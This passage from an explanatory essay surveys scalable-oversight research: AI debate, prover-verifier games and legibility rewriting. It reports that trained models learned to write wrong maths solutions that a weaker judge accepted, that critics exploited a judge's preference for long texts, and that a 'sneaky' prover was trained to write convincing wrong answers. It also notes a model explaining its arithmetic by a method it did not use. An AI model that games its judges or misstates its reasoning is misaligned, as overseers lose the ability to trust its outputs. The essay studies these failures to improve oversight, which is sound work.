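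Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Irving and colleagues meant debate as a way to train AI. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell as it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and held up for much longer. Training with the true answers gave 77.3 per cent. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, critiques kept growing and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's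 preference for long texts.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Another approach trains the proposer to write arguments that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a small model to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. They then trained a much larger model in two roles. In the helpful role it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the small model, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. They then trained the small model on the new wrong solutions and repeated the cycle.

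In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions hard to read, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes on them as on less optimised ones. After training with the prover-verifier game, people could judge the model's helpful solutions about as well as those it wrote before training. But the model gained only half as much accuracy as it did from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60 per cent with the game and 80 per cent with training for correctness alone.

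Kim and Lee avoid this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. In their experiment, the original solutions were right 57.0 per cent of the time and the rewritten ones 56.9 per cent. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge. They call a rewritten solution faithful if it has the same final answer as the original, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

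Kirchner and colleagues state that their method isn't meant to reveal how the model reasoned. A reader who only wants to know whether an answer is right may not need to know how the model reached it. For example, Claude explains its addition of 36 and 59 by describing carrying the one. This is a clear, checkable argument that the sum is 95, although Claude did not find the sum that way.

### Understanding the conclusion or trusting the opponent

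If the proposer loses over the number 1,048,575, the judge knows exactly what was wrong with the count, but the judge learns less if the proposer wins. The judge has then seen 20 steps that hold up and knows that an opponent with every incentive to find an error did not show one. The judge therefore has a reason to believe the count but still couldn't explain why it is right.

How much confidence a judge should have in an argument that survives debate depends on the opponent's skill. Suppose the judge thinks a long argument has an even chance of containing a serious flaw. If the opponent would expose such a flaw nine times in ten, an argument that survives has a 9 per cent chance of being flawed. If the opponent would expose it only one time in ten, the chance is 47 per cent. Both debates may look the same to the judge, who therefore needs other evidence of how often the opponent misses flaws,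 such as its record on arguments with planted errors. A judge can rely on a formal certificate without having to trust an opponent in this way.

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman hopes that debates will end at a point where the human fully understands why the answer is correct, without deferring much to the AI. That may be realistic for the last step, but for the rest of the debate tree, the judge relies on the opponent to have chosen the right path.

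One sign of understanding is being able to answer a related question that the debate did not cover. Carro and colleagues tested this with a separate group. For example, people read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answered a question about an accident in 2000. The group was right 58.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as people who answered the question under debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. It may, but the result was not significantly better than guessing, and someone could answer the accident question correctly after learning only that supersonic airliners had existed.

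The difference between belief and understanding matters when a situation changes. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a patient should have an operation, and the debate comes down to whether the main trial included people with weak kidneys. The patient confirms that it did and agrees to the operation. This can be as reasonable as following a doctor's advice after a second opinion. But if a new drug becomes available a month later, she won't know whether the advice still holds, because she examined only one of the considerations behind it.

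Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a debate follows one line of evidence, while many decisions depend on several. They suggest that one side could summarise the overall balance of evidence and let the other challenge any part of it. This works when the considerations add up, as the prime counts do, but they don't know whether it works in general. The considerations in the patient's decision about her operation may not add up this way.
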